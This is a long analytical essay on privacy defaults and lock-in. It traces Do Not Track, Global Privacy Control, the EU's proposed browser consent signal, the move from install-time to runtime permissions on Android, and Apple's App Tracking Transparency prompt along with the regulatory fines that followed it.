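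Do Not Track (DNT) is an opt-out signal, a message that the browser sends to every site stating the user's privacy choice. It blocked nothing by itself, and no law required sites to obey it. A 2013 California law only required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal. *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (Zimmeck, 2026) notes that most sites complied by stating in their privacy policies that they did not respect it.

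The advertisers' trade body, the Digital Advertising Alliance, had nevertheless voluntarily agreed with the US government that its members would honour DNT if the browser did not send it by default. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. The alliance told its members that they could ignore the signal from any browser that set it automatically, on the grounds that the user had not chosen it.

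Some supporters of the signal agreed. Mozilla left DNT off by default in Firefox, arguing that it should express the user's own decision. Roy Fielding, who was co-editing the standard, patched the widely used Apache web server to ignore DNT from Internet Explorer 10. He titled the patch "Apache does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards". Apache reversed it a few weeks later.

The objection is right that a preset signal is weak evidence of what a particular user wants, but so is the setting that advertisers preferred. Someone who left DNT off had usually made no choice either, and companies took the silence as permission. The dispute was therefore about who should have to change the setting. Johnson and Goldstein's findings on donors show how much can depend on that. Advertisers could accept honouring a signal that a few determined people switched on, but not one that a major browser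 sent by default.

Zimmeck calls Microsoft's decision fateful for DNT. It gave advertisers a respectable reason to withdraw, but the signal had other weaknesses. In *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?*, Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025) point out that the DNT standard left companies and regulators to define "tracking", and that the industry cited the lack of an agreed definition and of any law when it ignored the signal. A more cautious default at Microsoft might have preserved the advertisers' voluntary promise, but it wouldn't have obliged them to keep it. Browser makers have since been removing the setting, and Mozilla refers its users to a successor.

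### A signal that some laws make binding

The successor is Global Privacy Control (GPC). The browser again attaches a short message to its requests, but the meaning is narrower. The user is asking the site not to sell or share personal data with other companies, and not to target ads based on the user's activity elsewhere. The site may still record what the user does on its own pages. GPC has only an "on" value, so a browser with the setting off sends nothing.

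California has required companies to honour Global Privacy Control (GPC) since January 2021. Colorado followed in July 2024, Connecticut in January 2025, New Jersey in July 2025 and Oregon in January 2026. Regulators have enforced the rule, and in 2025 California reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health publisher Healthline. All five states' requirements took effect before the W3C finished the GPC specification, which was still a working draft in spring 2026.

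The duty has limits. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) explains that California's privacy act covers a business only if it has annual revenue of at least $25 million, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earns at least half its revenue from selling such data. A covered business may still pass data to contractors that promise not to use it for their own purposes.

Compliance is better than it was under DNT but still poor. *PrivAudit* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than half of websites honoured GPC in all the consent codes they pass to advertisers. ITPro reports that 87 percent of American sites ignored opt-out signals after Google's change to Analytics, up from 81 percent before. The two counts probably use different tests, but neither suggests that making a signal binding is enough to make companies obey it. About 388,000 sites publicly declared support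 for GPC in April 2026, but a declaration doesn't show that a site acts on the signal.

GPC also reaches few people who don't look for it. Brave and DuckDuckGo send it by default, but Firefox users must find the setting. From 1 January 2027, California's Opt Me Out Act will require every company that makes a browser to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal, but won't require it to be on by default. If people behave as they did with earlier browser settings, most will keep the default, so the browser makers' choice will determine how many Californians opt out.

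Colorado restricts that choice. Its rules forbid a browser that comes pre-installed on a device to send the signal by default, even if the device maker advertises privacy. A browser that the user installs may send it by default if it is designed to protect privacy. Brave can therefore turn GPC on for people who download it, but Apple can't do the same for Safari on a new iPhone. Colorado has thus adopted the advertisers' reply to Microsoft as law, at least for pre-installed software.

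Zimmeck, who helps edit the GPC specification, argues that this is the wrong distinction. People who buy a product because its maker promises privacy have already chosen privacy, and a maker that leaves the protection off might be deceiving them under federal consumer law. California accepts that choosing a privacy-protecting product can count as opting out. Zimmeck would still bar a browser from turning the signal on by default if its maker doesn't promise privacy. A user's protection would then depend on how the browser is advertised, which is an odd basis for a privacy right, but Colorado's distinction between downloaded and pre-installed software is no better a guide to what users want.

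The same dispute has arisen over AI training. Website owners can tell AI companies not to train on their pages, and many web-hosting and similar platforms now do this for them by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that such defaults accounted for between 15 and 78 percent of the opt-outs it measured. Whether an opt-out set by default counts as the owner's decision is still an open legal question.

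### Europe's attempt to replace the banner

Zimmeck and colleagues' analysis of EU rules shows why an American-style signal such as GPC would not remove Europe's banners by itself. GPC can refuse or withdraw consent but can't give it, and the absence of a signal doesn't count as consent because EU law requires a clear act. The ePrivacy Directive also requires consent for many cookies whose data the site never shares, and GPC doesn't cover those. Even where GPC applies, no EU law stops a site from showing its banner.

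The European Commission first tried to change the browser's role in 2017, when it proposed replacing the directive with an ePrivacy Regulation. The proposal would have required browsers to make users choose from a set of privacy options. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) criticizes it for rejecting protective defaults, which 81.2 percent of citizens who answered the Commission's consultation had supported. EU data protection regulators expressed "grave concern". The European Parliament wanted a binding signal, but industry resisted and the member states could not agree. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

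The European Commission tried again on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have obliged websites to accept a choice sent automatically by the browser, the operating system or a separate program. Users could have set it site by site, and a site that received a refusal could not have asked again for at least six months. News media would have been exempt.

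| | Do Not Track | GPC in California | Article 88b as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can express | Permission or refusal | Refusal only | Permission or refusal |
| If the browser sends nothing | The site may track | The site may track | The site still needs consent |
| Duty to obey | None | Yes, for covered businesses | Yes, except for news media |

Supporters argued that the banner had failed the people it was meant to protect. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) quotes an open letter in which researchers at European universities called the consent system a democratic, social and economic failure and said signals were technically feasible. Max Schrems, of the privacy organisation noyb, said the tracking industry feared any simple way for consumers to refuse. In September 2026, 19 consumer groups, businesses and academic bodies asked the EU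 to restore the article, which they considered the only simplification in the package that would benefit ordinary people (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*).

The opponents' main argument was economic. Germany and France warned that binding signals could harm European businesses. The Commission wrote the news exemption because it was concerned that publishers' loss of advertising income could weaken journalism and therefore democracy. The Chrome case gives this concern some support, since publishers earned materially less from visitors without third-party cookies. But the exemption would have left banners on news sites, which are among the places people see them most often.

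Google also opposed the article, according to noyb and other campaigners, who blame its lobbying for the outcome. It had a commercial reason to do so, since a single refusal in the browser could cut off tracking data from thousands of sites that carry its advertisements. But moving consent into the browser would also give more power to browser makers, including Google, and smaller advertising firms had already complained about that power when Google planned to remove cookies from Chrome. If the campaigners are right about Google's position, advertising income probably mattered more to it than control of the consent screen.

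The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped Article 88b from its draft in June 2026 and agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. That position keeps cookie consent in the ePrivacy Directive and lists six purposes that would not need consent, including counting a site's audience and measuring advertisements matched only to the page. A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text. Germany thought a three-month wait was long enough.

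None of this is law yet. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) and can negotiate with the Council only after that. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and in October Stroebele Romero (2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*) described the Parliament's camps as still far apart. The Parliament could vote to restore the binding signal, but the member states would have to accept it.

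### How the remedy became the norm

European lawmakers required consent because browsers and websites tracked people by default. Banners were one way to meet that requirement, and an industry has grown around them. Specialist companies sell consent screens, and the advertising trade body IAB Europe maintains a framework that passes each user's answer to hundreds of firms. Zimmeck and colleagues report that the EU's highest court upheld findings that this framework breaches the GDPR. IAB Europe responded by revising the framework, and the banners that feed it are still in use.

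A company that would have preferred no consent rule in 2009 may now defend the banner, because the realistic alternative is a browser setting that the company doesn't design and the user has to change only once. The banner lets each site choose the wording, the buttons and, within limits, how often to ask. That control is worth money because these details strongly affected consent in the German experiment.

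This is lock-in only if a better option is available. The technology exists, and GPC shows that browsers and websites can use it at scale, but Europe does not require websites to obey it. Germany provides a small test of a signal without that requirement. It created a legal framework for programs that manage a user's consent across websites but let websites ignore their signals, and by June 2026 the regulator had certified only one program. The obstacle is therefore mostly legal and commercial. This case fits the strict definition of lock-in fairly well, although nobody has yet shown how a binding signal that can also give consent would work across European sites, or what it would cost publishers.

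The consent rule itself can still change. Since February 2026, British sites have no longer needed consent for some analytics and security cookies, and the Council's six exemptions would have a similar effect in the EU. Both reforms reduce how often sites must ask, but sites still design the question, and browsers keep the default their makers chose.

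## Android permissions from installation screens to prompts during use

Google writes the permission screens for every Android app, whereas websites write their own consent banners. Google also decides when those screens appear and runs Android's main app store. This makes it a gatekeeper, a company that can set the terms on which others get access. In 2015 Google began to replace Android's original permission model, even though developers had already built hundreds of thousands of apps on it.

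### All or nothing at installation

Under Android's original model, developers listed the permissions an app requested in a file packaged with it. When a user pressed "Download" in Google's store, a final page displayed the list. The user could accept everything or cancel the installation, but could not refuse individual permissions. As Felt, Ha and colleagues explain in *Android Permissions* (2012), Google did not review apps at the time and relied on this page to alert people to intrusive ones. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, from keeping the screen on to sending text messages.

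Phone makers and mobile carriers could bypass even this page. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*, they could preinstall apps with permissions already granted, without telling the user.

The all-or-nothing choice gave developers a reason to request more permissions than their apps needed. The maker of a torch app, for example, might want users' locations to sell better-targeted advertisements. Anyone who wanted the torch had to hand over their location too, and few people would look for another torch app because of one line in a list. Requesting too little was riskier, because a missing permission could break a feature, and adding it later meant asking users to approve an update. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier analysis that found roughly a third of the apps tested had more permissions than they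 needed. Some of these extra permissions were probably requested by mistake, since research had also shown that developers did not fully understand the permissions.

### Few people read the list

Felt and colleagues tested whether the installation page worked as a warning. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. Only 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app.

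The survey also asked each person what three permissions allowed an app to do. Just under 3 percent of the people who answered all three questions (eight of 302) got them all right. An answer counted as correct only if it included every true option and no false one, though 53 percent of answers included at least one true option. The screen itself caused some mistakes. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and about a third of the people asked about it thought it let an app charge their credit card.

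People can misreport their habits, so the researchers also watched 25 users install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security to them. Of the 24 users they could classify, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it and had stopped. Another participant had gradually stopped worrying about location because so many apps requested it.

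The laboratory group was small, but the share who looked closely, 17 percent, matches the result of the survey, which recruited people differently. The page did help a minority, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people might protect others by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants consulted while choosing an app. For most users, though, the permissions the developer listed were in effect the default.

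### What apps did with their access

To study what apps did after installation, Wijesekera and colleagues modified Android to record each time an app tried to use a protected resource, and 36 people used the modified phones as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75 percent of the requests came when the user could not see any sign that the app was running, including 60 percent that came when the screen was off.

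At the end of the week, the participants saw screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request. Together they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35 percent, and they considered just over half of those irrelevant to what the app did. For example, one participant did not understand why an alarm clock app needed their location.

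These answers overstate what people would refuse in practice if refusing has drawbacks for them. The participants were judging past events and did not face the consequences of refusing. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, withholding data from apps broke some function in a third of them.

Android could not practically ask for permission every time, because apps in the logs obtained location data, text messages or browsing history about 5,100 times per person per day, or between three and four times a minute. Asking only on first use, as iPhones did, would avoid constant prompts but would not cover most later access. A person might share their location while looking at a map and not expect the app to keep checking it after the screen turned off. Android had an icon to show that an app was using GPS, but apps usually found the location in other ways, and the icon appeared for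 only 0.04 percent of location requests.

### A new model with a three-year escape

Google chose to have apps request permissions on first use. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, an app that follows this model starts without any of the permissions Android classes as dangerous, such as access to location, contacts and the camera. A messaging app might ask for the microphone when the user first tries to record a voice message. The user can refuse and still use the rest of the app, and can change the answer later in the phone's settings.

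At first, however, each developer could decide whether to follow the new model. Every Android app declares a target version, which is the version of the system it was written for. This lets a new phone treat an old app as its developer expected, so that a system update doesn't break it. An app that targeted Android 5.1 therefore still received all its permissions at installation, even on a phone running Android 6.0. Its developer could keep adding features and fixing bugs without changing the target.

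Google gave developers about three years to switch to prompts during use, partly because Android phones from different makers ran many versions of the system. In *Delaying Informed Consent*, Mayya and Viswanathan (2019) measured which developers used the delay. They installed 13,599 popular apps on simulated phones and updated them every month from April 2016 to March 2018, recording each app's permissions and the Android version it targeted. They called a permission essential if more than 75 percent of similar apps asked for it. By this test, location is essential for a navigation app, but the phone's call log isn't.

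Apps that requested more non-essential sensitive permissions relative to routine ones were slower to move to Android 6.0. Essential permissions made no difference. The researchers found no such delay among the same apps in the earlier move to Android 5, which had not changed the installation page. This counts against the idea that their developers were simply slow to update. The 75 percent rule is crude because it treats the permission behind any unusual feature as unnecessary, but that alone would not explain why the delay began with Android 6.0. Viswanathan told Maryland Today that the researchers had expected operational reasons for the delay, not a strategic one.

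After apps switched to prompts during use, they requested about 6 percent fewer non-essential permissions than matched apps that had not switched, and just as many essential ones. Developers apparently expected users to refuse requests that made no sense, but apps kept most of their non-essential requests.

In the published version of the study, Mayya and Viswanathan (2025) report that apps that delayed the switch to prompts during use lost downloads and received lower ratings, and that apps with advertising were more likely to delay. NYU Stern's summary, *To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?*, attributes the losses partly to Google's store making those apps less visible and partly to users noticing that they could not refuse permissions. Some developers evidently thought continued access to data was worth the losses, or did not know to expect them.

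Google eventually stopped letting developers choose to target old versions of Android. Cunningham (2017), in *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come*, announced that the store would refuse new apps that targeted old versions from August 2018, and updates to existing apps that did so from that November. The minimum version would then rise every year.

| Year | Change | Apps that could still avoid the prompts |
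|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Android 6.0 introduces prompts for apps that target it | Any app that kept an older target |
| 2018 | Google's store requires new apps and updates to target Android 8.0 or later | Store apps that received no updates, and apps from other sources |
| 2019 | Android 10 warns users when they first open an app that targets Android 5.1 or earlier | The same apps, with a warning |
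| 2023 | Android 14 refuses to install apps that target a version before 6.0 | Apps already on the phone |

During 2018 more than 150,000 apps added support for the new prompts, according to Cunningham (2019). He also reported that over 95 percent of the spyware Google detected outside its store deliberately targeted Android 5.1 or earlier to avoid them. Major Chinese app stores also planned to require apps to target at least Android 8.0 in 2019, which would extend the policy beyond Google's own store. But Android itself did not block apps targeting Android 5.1 or earlier until 2023. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, Google's documentation for Android 14, apps installed before the phone was upgraded are exempt.

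This is technical dependence, and Google overcame it without persuading every developer. It blocked developers who kept the old target from publishing updates in the main store, rather than offering the large subsidy that Arthur's model would require. It limited the disruption by leaving abandoned apps alone. Google has kept raising the minimum target each year, even though the original problem has passed. According to Android Developers, new apps and updates for phones have had to target Android 16 since 31 August 2026. Google can therefore attach a new restriction to a new version and know roughly when actively maintained apps will have to accept it.

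### Permissions that expire

Android 6.0 let users withdraw a permission they had granted, but otherwise it lasted indefinitely. Later versions let users limit when an app had access and how much it got. Android 10 let them share their location with an app only while using it. Android 11 added a one-time option for location, the microphone and the camera, and Android 12 let users share only an approximate location.

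When Android 10 let people limit location access to times when an app was in use, they chose that limit for two-thirds of location grants, according to *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021). Across all the permissions studied, people who had just granted one said 24 percent of the time that they would have preferred a temporary grant. Android's earlier choice between a lasting grant and a refusal had therefore given many users no way to express a preference for more limited access.

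Android 11 also began to remove an app's permissions automatically if the user had not used it for a few months. From December 2021 Google extended this to phones running Android 6.0 to 10, as Visontay and Jiang (2021) describe in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*. Google delivered the feature through Google Play services, which it updates separately from the operating system, so it did not have to wait for phone makers to issue a new version of Android.

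Automatic removal makes use of the default effect, because a forgotten app now loses its access instead of keeping it when the user does nothing. But the feature has large gaps. It is on by default only for apps that target Android 11 or later, and users must turn it on for apps that target older versions. Developers can ask users to exempt an app, which makes sense if the app works mostly in the background. Apps that people open often also keep their access, even if people know about or need very little of it.

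### How often people refuse

The best large sample of real decisions comes from Cao and colleagues. Between November 2019 and May 2020, 1,719 people in ten countries and regions ran a research app on their own phones for 30 days. The app recorded 36,152 permission decisions and asked people about some of them immediately afterwards. Participants refused 16.7 percent of requests. An earlier American study with 157 participants had found a refusal rate of 16 percent, so refusals had not become less common as people grew used to the prompts, although the two groups differ too much to rule out a small change.

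| Permission or place | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Microphone | 30% |
| Calendar | 25% |
| Contacts | 19% |
| Location | 15% |
| Storage | 12% |
| All permissions, Hong Kong | 32.7% |
| All permissions, United States | 12.0% |

People refused 26.9 percent of the requests that surprised them, compared with 12.2 percent of those they had expected. This is strong evidence that the context of a prompt matters, since the installation page gave people much less information to base a decision on. The reasons people gave are also consistent with this. The most common reason for granting a permission was to use a feature that needed it. Common reasons for refusing were that the person didn't use the feature or thought the app shouldn't need the access. Few said they just wanted to dismiss the prompt.

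People also refused fewer requests when an app displayed its own explanation before the prompt (7.1 percent, compared with 15.4 percent without one). An explanation may help people understand a reasonable request, but it also comes from a party that wants the data and is trying to persuade them. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 apps that found a significant proportion of such explanations misstated the purpose.

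The 16.7 percent refusal rate leaves out people who refused in an app's own explanation screen, because the app could then skip the official prompt. The researchers confirmed 540 such cases in English, enough to raise the overall rate to about 18 percent. The sample was also unusual, because participants had to give the research app access to Android's accessibility service, which can read the screen and which some phone agents also use. People willing to do that for $10 are probably less cautious than average. They also installed an average of 42 apps each during the month, so they may have been more used to prompts than most users.

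Very few people returned to a decision later. Only 8 percent of decisions were made in the settings menu, and 40 percent of those, or about 3 percent of all decisions, withdrew a permission the user had granted earlier. Yet people's most common reason for refusing a request was that they could grant it later. Being able to change an answer seems to have helped mainly by making refusal feel safe, and much less by leading people to review permissions they had already granted.

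### Better timing and the limits of asking

Google changed Android permissions substantially. It let users refuse a permission and still use the app, had apps ask during use instead of only at installation, and made grants easy to withdraw. Under the old model, users would have had to give up the app to make any of the refusals that Cao and colleagues recorded.

Cao's participants each made only about 21 permission decisions in 30 days. At that rate, there is a modest risk that the new prompts wear people down as the old list did, and the better context is probably worth the interruption. Michael and Roesner raise the same concern about frequent approval prompts in AI agents. The number of decisions on Android is low only because the system usually asks once and then allows thousands of later uses. Limiting a permission to when the app is open blocks some of those uses, but it doesn't show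 the user what the app collects during that time.

People can misunderstand a permission request even when it is well timed. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* combined the real settings of 4,636 Android users with interviews and surveys, and identified several common misunderstandings of the newer model. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox* (2026), which tracked the decisions of 525 Chinese users, raises the concern that prompts interrupt people mid-task and may undermine meaningful consent. A request that appears just after someone presses "record" is easier to understand but also harder to refuse, because the person wants to record.

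*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) describes a system that would reduce the user's role by allowing appropriate requests, blocking inappropriate ones and asking the user only when it could not decide. It would learn from each person's earlier choices and the circumstances of the request. In tests it predicted people's decisions with 96.8 percent accuracy, making about a quarter as many errors as asking on first use. Android's standard model still leaves these decisions to users, who grant permissions in broad categories that Google defines. Google has split some categories, for example by separating precise from approximate location, but the permissions do not specify the purpose for which an app may use the data.

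Android also does not prompt users for network access while they use an app. In 2011 the installation page listed it as "Full Internet access", but a user who objected had to give up the app. Android now treats it as a normal permission, which the system grants automatically at installation, according to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*. CommonsWare's *Requesting Permissions*, a guide for programmers, calls network access the biggest exception to the rule that normal permissions have little effect on the user, and says it is an exception because so many apps want it.

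Android asks users whether an app may read their contacts, but not whether it may send those contacts to a server. Google had some justification for leaving network access out of the prompts, since people would soon approve a prompt without reading it if it appeared in almost every app. But many free apps also use the network to load advertisements, so a simple way to refuse would have threatened their income. Technical convenience and reliance on advertising income both favour the present rule, but it isn't clear that a prompt would be better, so this case falls short of the strict test for lock-in.

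## Apple's tracking prompt and the reversal of a default by a platform owner

Apple introduced a prompt that made it harder for its developers to earn advertising income. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask users for permission before reading an identifier that advertisers use to recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple introduced the identifier in 2012, and until 2021 any app could read it unless the user had found the setting to prevent this.

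### From an unseen setting to a question in each app

The Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA) is a random number that Apple assigns to each device. It does for apps what a third-party cookie does for websites.

Under the old arrangement, which Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, describe as implicit consent, users could limit tracking in the phone's settings, but apps did not have to mention it. On 26 April 2021 Apple released iOS 14.5 with a new system called App Tracking Transparency (ATT):

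1. An app that wants the identifier must show a box in Apple's standard format, with one button to allow tracking and another marked "Ask App Not to Track".
2. If the user agrees, the phone gives the app the identifier.
3. If the user refuses, or the app never asks, the app receives only zeros.

An app could not ask again after a user refused, and users could stop all apps from asking with one switch in the settings. Developers could choose when the prompt appeared, such as after a player reached a new level in a game, and could add a sentence or two of explanation. Apple also continued to ban fingerprinting, which means recognising a phone from a combination of details such as its model, language and mobile carrier.

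### Two permission rates from the same data

Published permission rates vary widely, partly because they are based on different groups of people. PPC Land (2026) reports rates of 11 to 15 percent after the launch and an industry average of 38 percent in early 2026, but does not specify whether either figure includes people who never saw the prompt.

Kraft and colleagues separated the groups. They used records from a company that buys advertising space in apps, covering about 30 billion ad impressions a day in 19 countries. The records count impressions, so people who see many advertisements weigh more heavily than those who see few. For American iPhones and other Apple devices on 31 March 2022, the figures were:

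| Condition for tracking | Share meeting it, among those who met the earlier ones | Share of all Apple ad traffic still trackable |
|---|---|---|
| The user is an adult | 93% | 93% |
| The user has not stopped all apps from asking | 54% | 50% |
| The app asks | 93% | 47% |
| The user agrees | 36% | 17% |

Among people who saw the prompt, 36 percent allowed tracking, while 17 percent of all traffic was trackable. A year earlier, just before the change, 74 percent had been trackable. On Android, where Google left a similar identifier available by default, about 94 percent of traffic was trackable on both dates.

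The share of adult traffic from people who had opted out of tracking for the whole device rose from 21 to 46 percent. Kraft and colleagues suggest that repeated prompts may have annoyed people into opting out this way, or that the most privacy-conscious people did so first. If the second explanation is right, the 36 percent comes from people who were more willing than average to be tracked, and it overstates how many users in general would agree.

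Apple's prompt changed the default and also required everyone who saw it to choose. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ-donor experiment, people who had to choose agreed almost as often as people whose default was consent. iPhone users agreed to tracking much less often than they had left it on under the old default, which suggests that many had never accepted tracking and only had not switched it off. Apple's wording, which mentioned tracking "across other companies' apps and websites", probably also lowered the rate of agreement.

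### What advertisers and publishers lost

In the United States, advertisers paid 51 percent more to show an advertisement to a user they could track, according to Kraft and colleagues. If an untrackable impression costs 1, a trackable one costs 1.51, and the average price follows from the shares:

- before the change: 0.74 × 1.51 + 0.26 × 1 = 1.38
- after the change: 0.17 × 1.51 + 0.83 × 1 = 1.09

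The researchers treat this 21 percent fall as the loss of advertising revenue from Apple users. Losses across the 19 countries averaged about 15 percent and ranged from 5 percent in Romania to 26 percent in Brazil.

The estimate uses the price difference from a single month, February 2022, and assumes it also held before the change. It leaves out any change in the number of advertisements sold. Koschella also runs a mobile advertising company, Kayzen. Earlier studies of cookies put the revenue lost without tracking at 4 to 52 percent, so a loss of a fifth is plausible but far from settled.

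Facebook's advertisers could no longer target their advertisements as accurately. *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024) compared advertisements from the same advertisers and found that click-through rates fell 37.1 percent for those that depended heavily on data from outside Facebook, relative to those that depended on it less. Facebook's owner, Meta, expected to lose $10 billion in revenue, and its share price fell 26 percent, according to *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024).

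Few publishers responded to Apple's prompt by charging upfront for their apps. PPC Land describes a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler that compared Apple's store with Google's and found that the prompt raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points.

### What apps still collected

Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, examined 1,759 free apps from Apple's British store, each in a version from before iOS 14 and one from after the change. They searched the code for tracking libraries, ready-made components that send data to advertising and analytics companies. They then ran each app for 30 seconds without touching it and recorded what data it sent. They ran the older versions on a phone set to allow tracking and the newer ones on a phone set to refuse it.

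| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | None |
| Average number of tracking libraries per app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

Apple's block on the identifier worked. The other rows are harder to interpret, because an app may contain a library that it never uses, and a developer might want the phone's model to fix a fault. But the same details can be used for fingerprinting. Nine apps obtained a shared substitute identifier from Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers reported this to Apple in November 2021. When they checked again in February 2022, some apps were still obtaining the identifier and others had encrypted the exchange.

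About half the newer apps contained the component needed to read the identifier, but only a quarter had declared that they might ask for permission, so many developers apparently gave up the identifier without asking. This is compatible with the 93 percent that Kraft and colleagues report, because they weighted apps by advertising traffic, and the apps that show the most ads had the most reason to ask.

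Large companies also kept tracking methods that small ones lacked. Apple gives each company a separate identifier that works across that company's own apps, and a person who signs in to several services with a Google or Facebook account links those services directly. Kollnig and colleagues concluded that the change had improved privacy while concentrating data collection in fewer companies.

### Apple's own advertising

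Apple defines tracking as linking data from one company's app with data from other companies for advertising, or sharing data with a data broker. Its own advertising business uses data from its own services, so it never had to show the tracking prompt. Kollnig and colleagues cite early press reports that Apple's share of the mobile advertising market had tripled.

Apple can observe a lot without crossing that line. Leith (2026), in *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, intercepted traffic from an older iPhone in Ireland. The App Store sent Apple a record of searches and taps, along with identifiers for the user and the device, without asking for consent. A search for a diabetes app brought up an advertisement for one. An advertisement matched to the current search is less intrusive than a profile built from other companies' apps, but the user had no way to refuse the data collection.

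Since iOS 15 Apple has also asked for permission to personalise its own advertisements, but in friendlier terms than in the prompt for other companies' apps. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded in a preliminary assessment that the prompt for other companies steered people towards refusal and Apple's own steered them towards consent. The prompt for other companies used the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol, while Apple's used the phrase "personalised advertising". *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer Nick Heer, who points out that Apple put the button for refusal at the top of the prompt for other apps and at the bottom of its own.

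### The fines and the new prompt

Advertising and publishing associations complained to the French competition authority in October 2020, before Apple's prompt took effect. The authority refused to suspend the change but kept investigating. In March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position between April 2021 and July 2023.

The authority accepted that Apple could set privacy rules stricter than the law. Its objection, set out in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, was that Apple's method was neither necessary nor proportionate:

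- Apple's prompt did not produce valid consent under French law, so publishers had to show their own consent screen as well.
- One refusal was enough to stop tracking, but a user who agreed had to do so twice.
- Apple asked for no consent in its own apps until iOS 15, and only once after that.

France's privacy regulator had advised that small changes would let Apple's prompt collect legally valid consent without weakening the protection. This advice is the strongest part of the case because the regulator had no interest in helping advertisers. But the second question had some value, because the phone withholds the identifier when a user refuses in Apple's prompt. A refusal on the publisher's own screen, like one on a cookie banner, works only if the publisher respects it. German data protection authorities supported Apple's system, noting that not all publishers obeyed the law.

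Italy's competition authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double request. Germany closed its case in August 2026 without a fine or a formal finding of infringement, after Apple made binding commitments to redesign both prompts. Apple maintained that its existing prompt was "clear, easy-to-understand and effective" and said the commitments would let it keep offering the tool in Europe (MacRumors, *Apple Agrees to Make 'App Tracking Transparency' Changes in Germany*, 2026). Apple has appealed the French fine. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled on a procedural point but did not decide the merits, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

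The new prompt arrived with iOS 27.2 in late October 2026. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it is the only version available to apps in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and is optional elsewhere in the EU. It asks to "link your app activity" with other companies' data, and its buttons are "Allow" and "Reject". In Germany, publishers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and may combine Apple's request with the one privacy law requires. Apps throughout the EU may ask again after a year, unless the user has stopped all apps from asking.

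These changes may raise permission rates, although the Bundeskartellamt said that was not its aim. Letting apps repeat the request each year is likely to favour consent, because an app has good reason to ask again after a refusal and little reason to do so after a yes. But the competition authorities left the default in place, so an app that does not ask, or receives no answer, still gets zeros instead of the device's advertising identifier.

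### Why one release was enough

Apple had announced its plan by October 2020, so the industry had at least six months to prepare. The change came in one release, and Apple's phones stopped providing the identifier even to apps that had not been updated. Android developers, by contrast, could avoid Google's new permission prompts for about three years by leaving an app's target version unchanged.

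The change also broke little, since apps could still run and show ads, though less profitable ones. Even before the change, about a quarter of American ad traffic on Apple devices was untrackable, so advertising systems already had to work without the identifier some of the time.

Apple's control of the App Store helped it deal with workarounds that the phone could not block. IAPP's *Apple's ad-tracking changes take effect April 26* (2021) explains that a new store rule required permission for tracking of any kind, and that developers had to pass a review against this rule to stay in the store. Enforcement was imperfect, as Umeng's substitute identifier shows. But most publishers could hardly leave the store, since the Bundeskartellamt found that up to 60 percent of their turnover depended on Apple's distribution.

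Apple could also afford the change. It often takes a commission on app sales and in-app purchases, but it generally gets no share of publishers' advertising revenue. The losses therefore fell mainly on other companies, some of which competed with Apple for advertisers.

### Power over others' switching costs

Apple could change the old default more easily than others could. Publishers and advertisers depended on it, objected before it ended and lost money afterwards. A publisher that gave up the identifier while its competitors kept it would have earned less than they did. European law had already required consent for most of this tracking, and Kollnig and colleagues found it worrying that one company's decision seemed to achieve more than years of work by regulators. On this reading, the case shows how much power Apple had but is little evidence of how strong the lock-in was.

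Much of that is right, and it shows that any general claim that a default is locked in is incomplete. Switching costs keep a default in place only if they fall on whoever decides, or if those who bear them can block the decision. Here the costs were large for publishers and small for Apple, so Apple was never locked in to the old default, which lasted until 2021 because Apple didn't change it.

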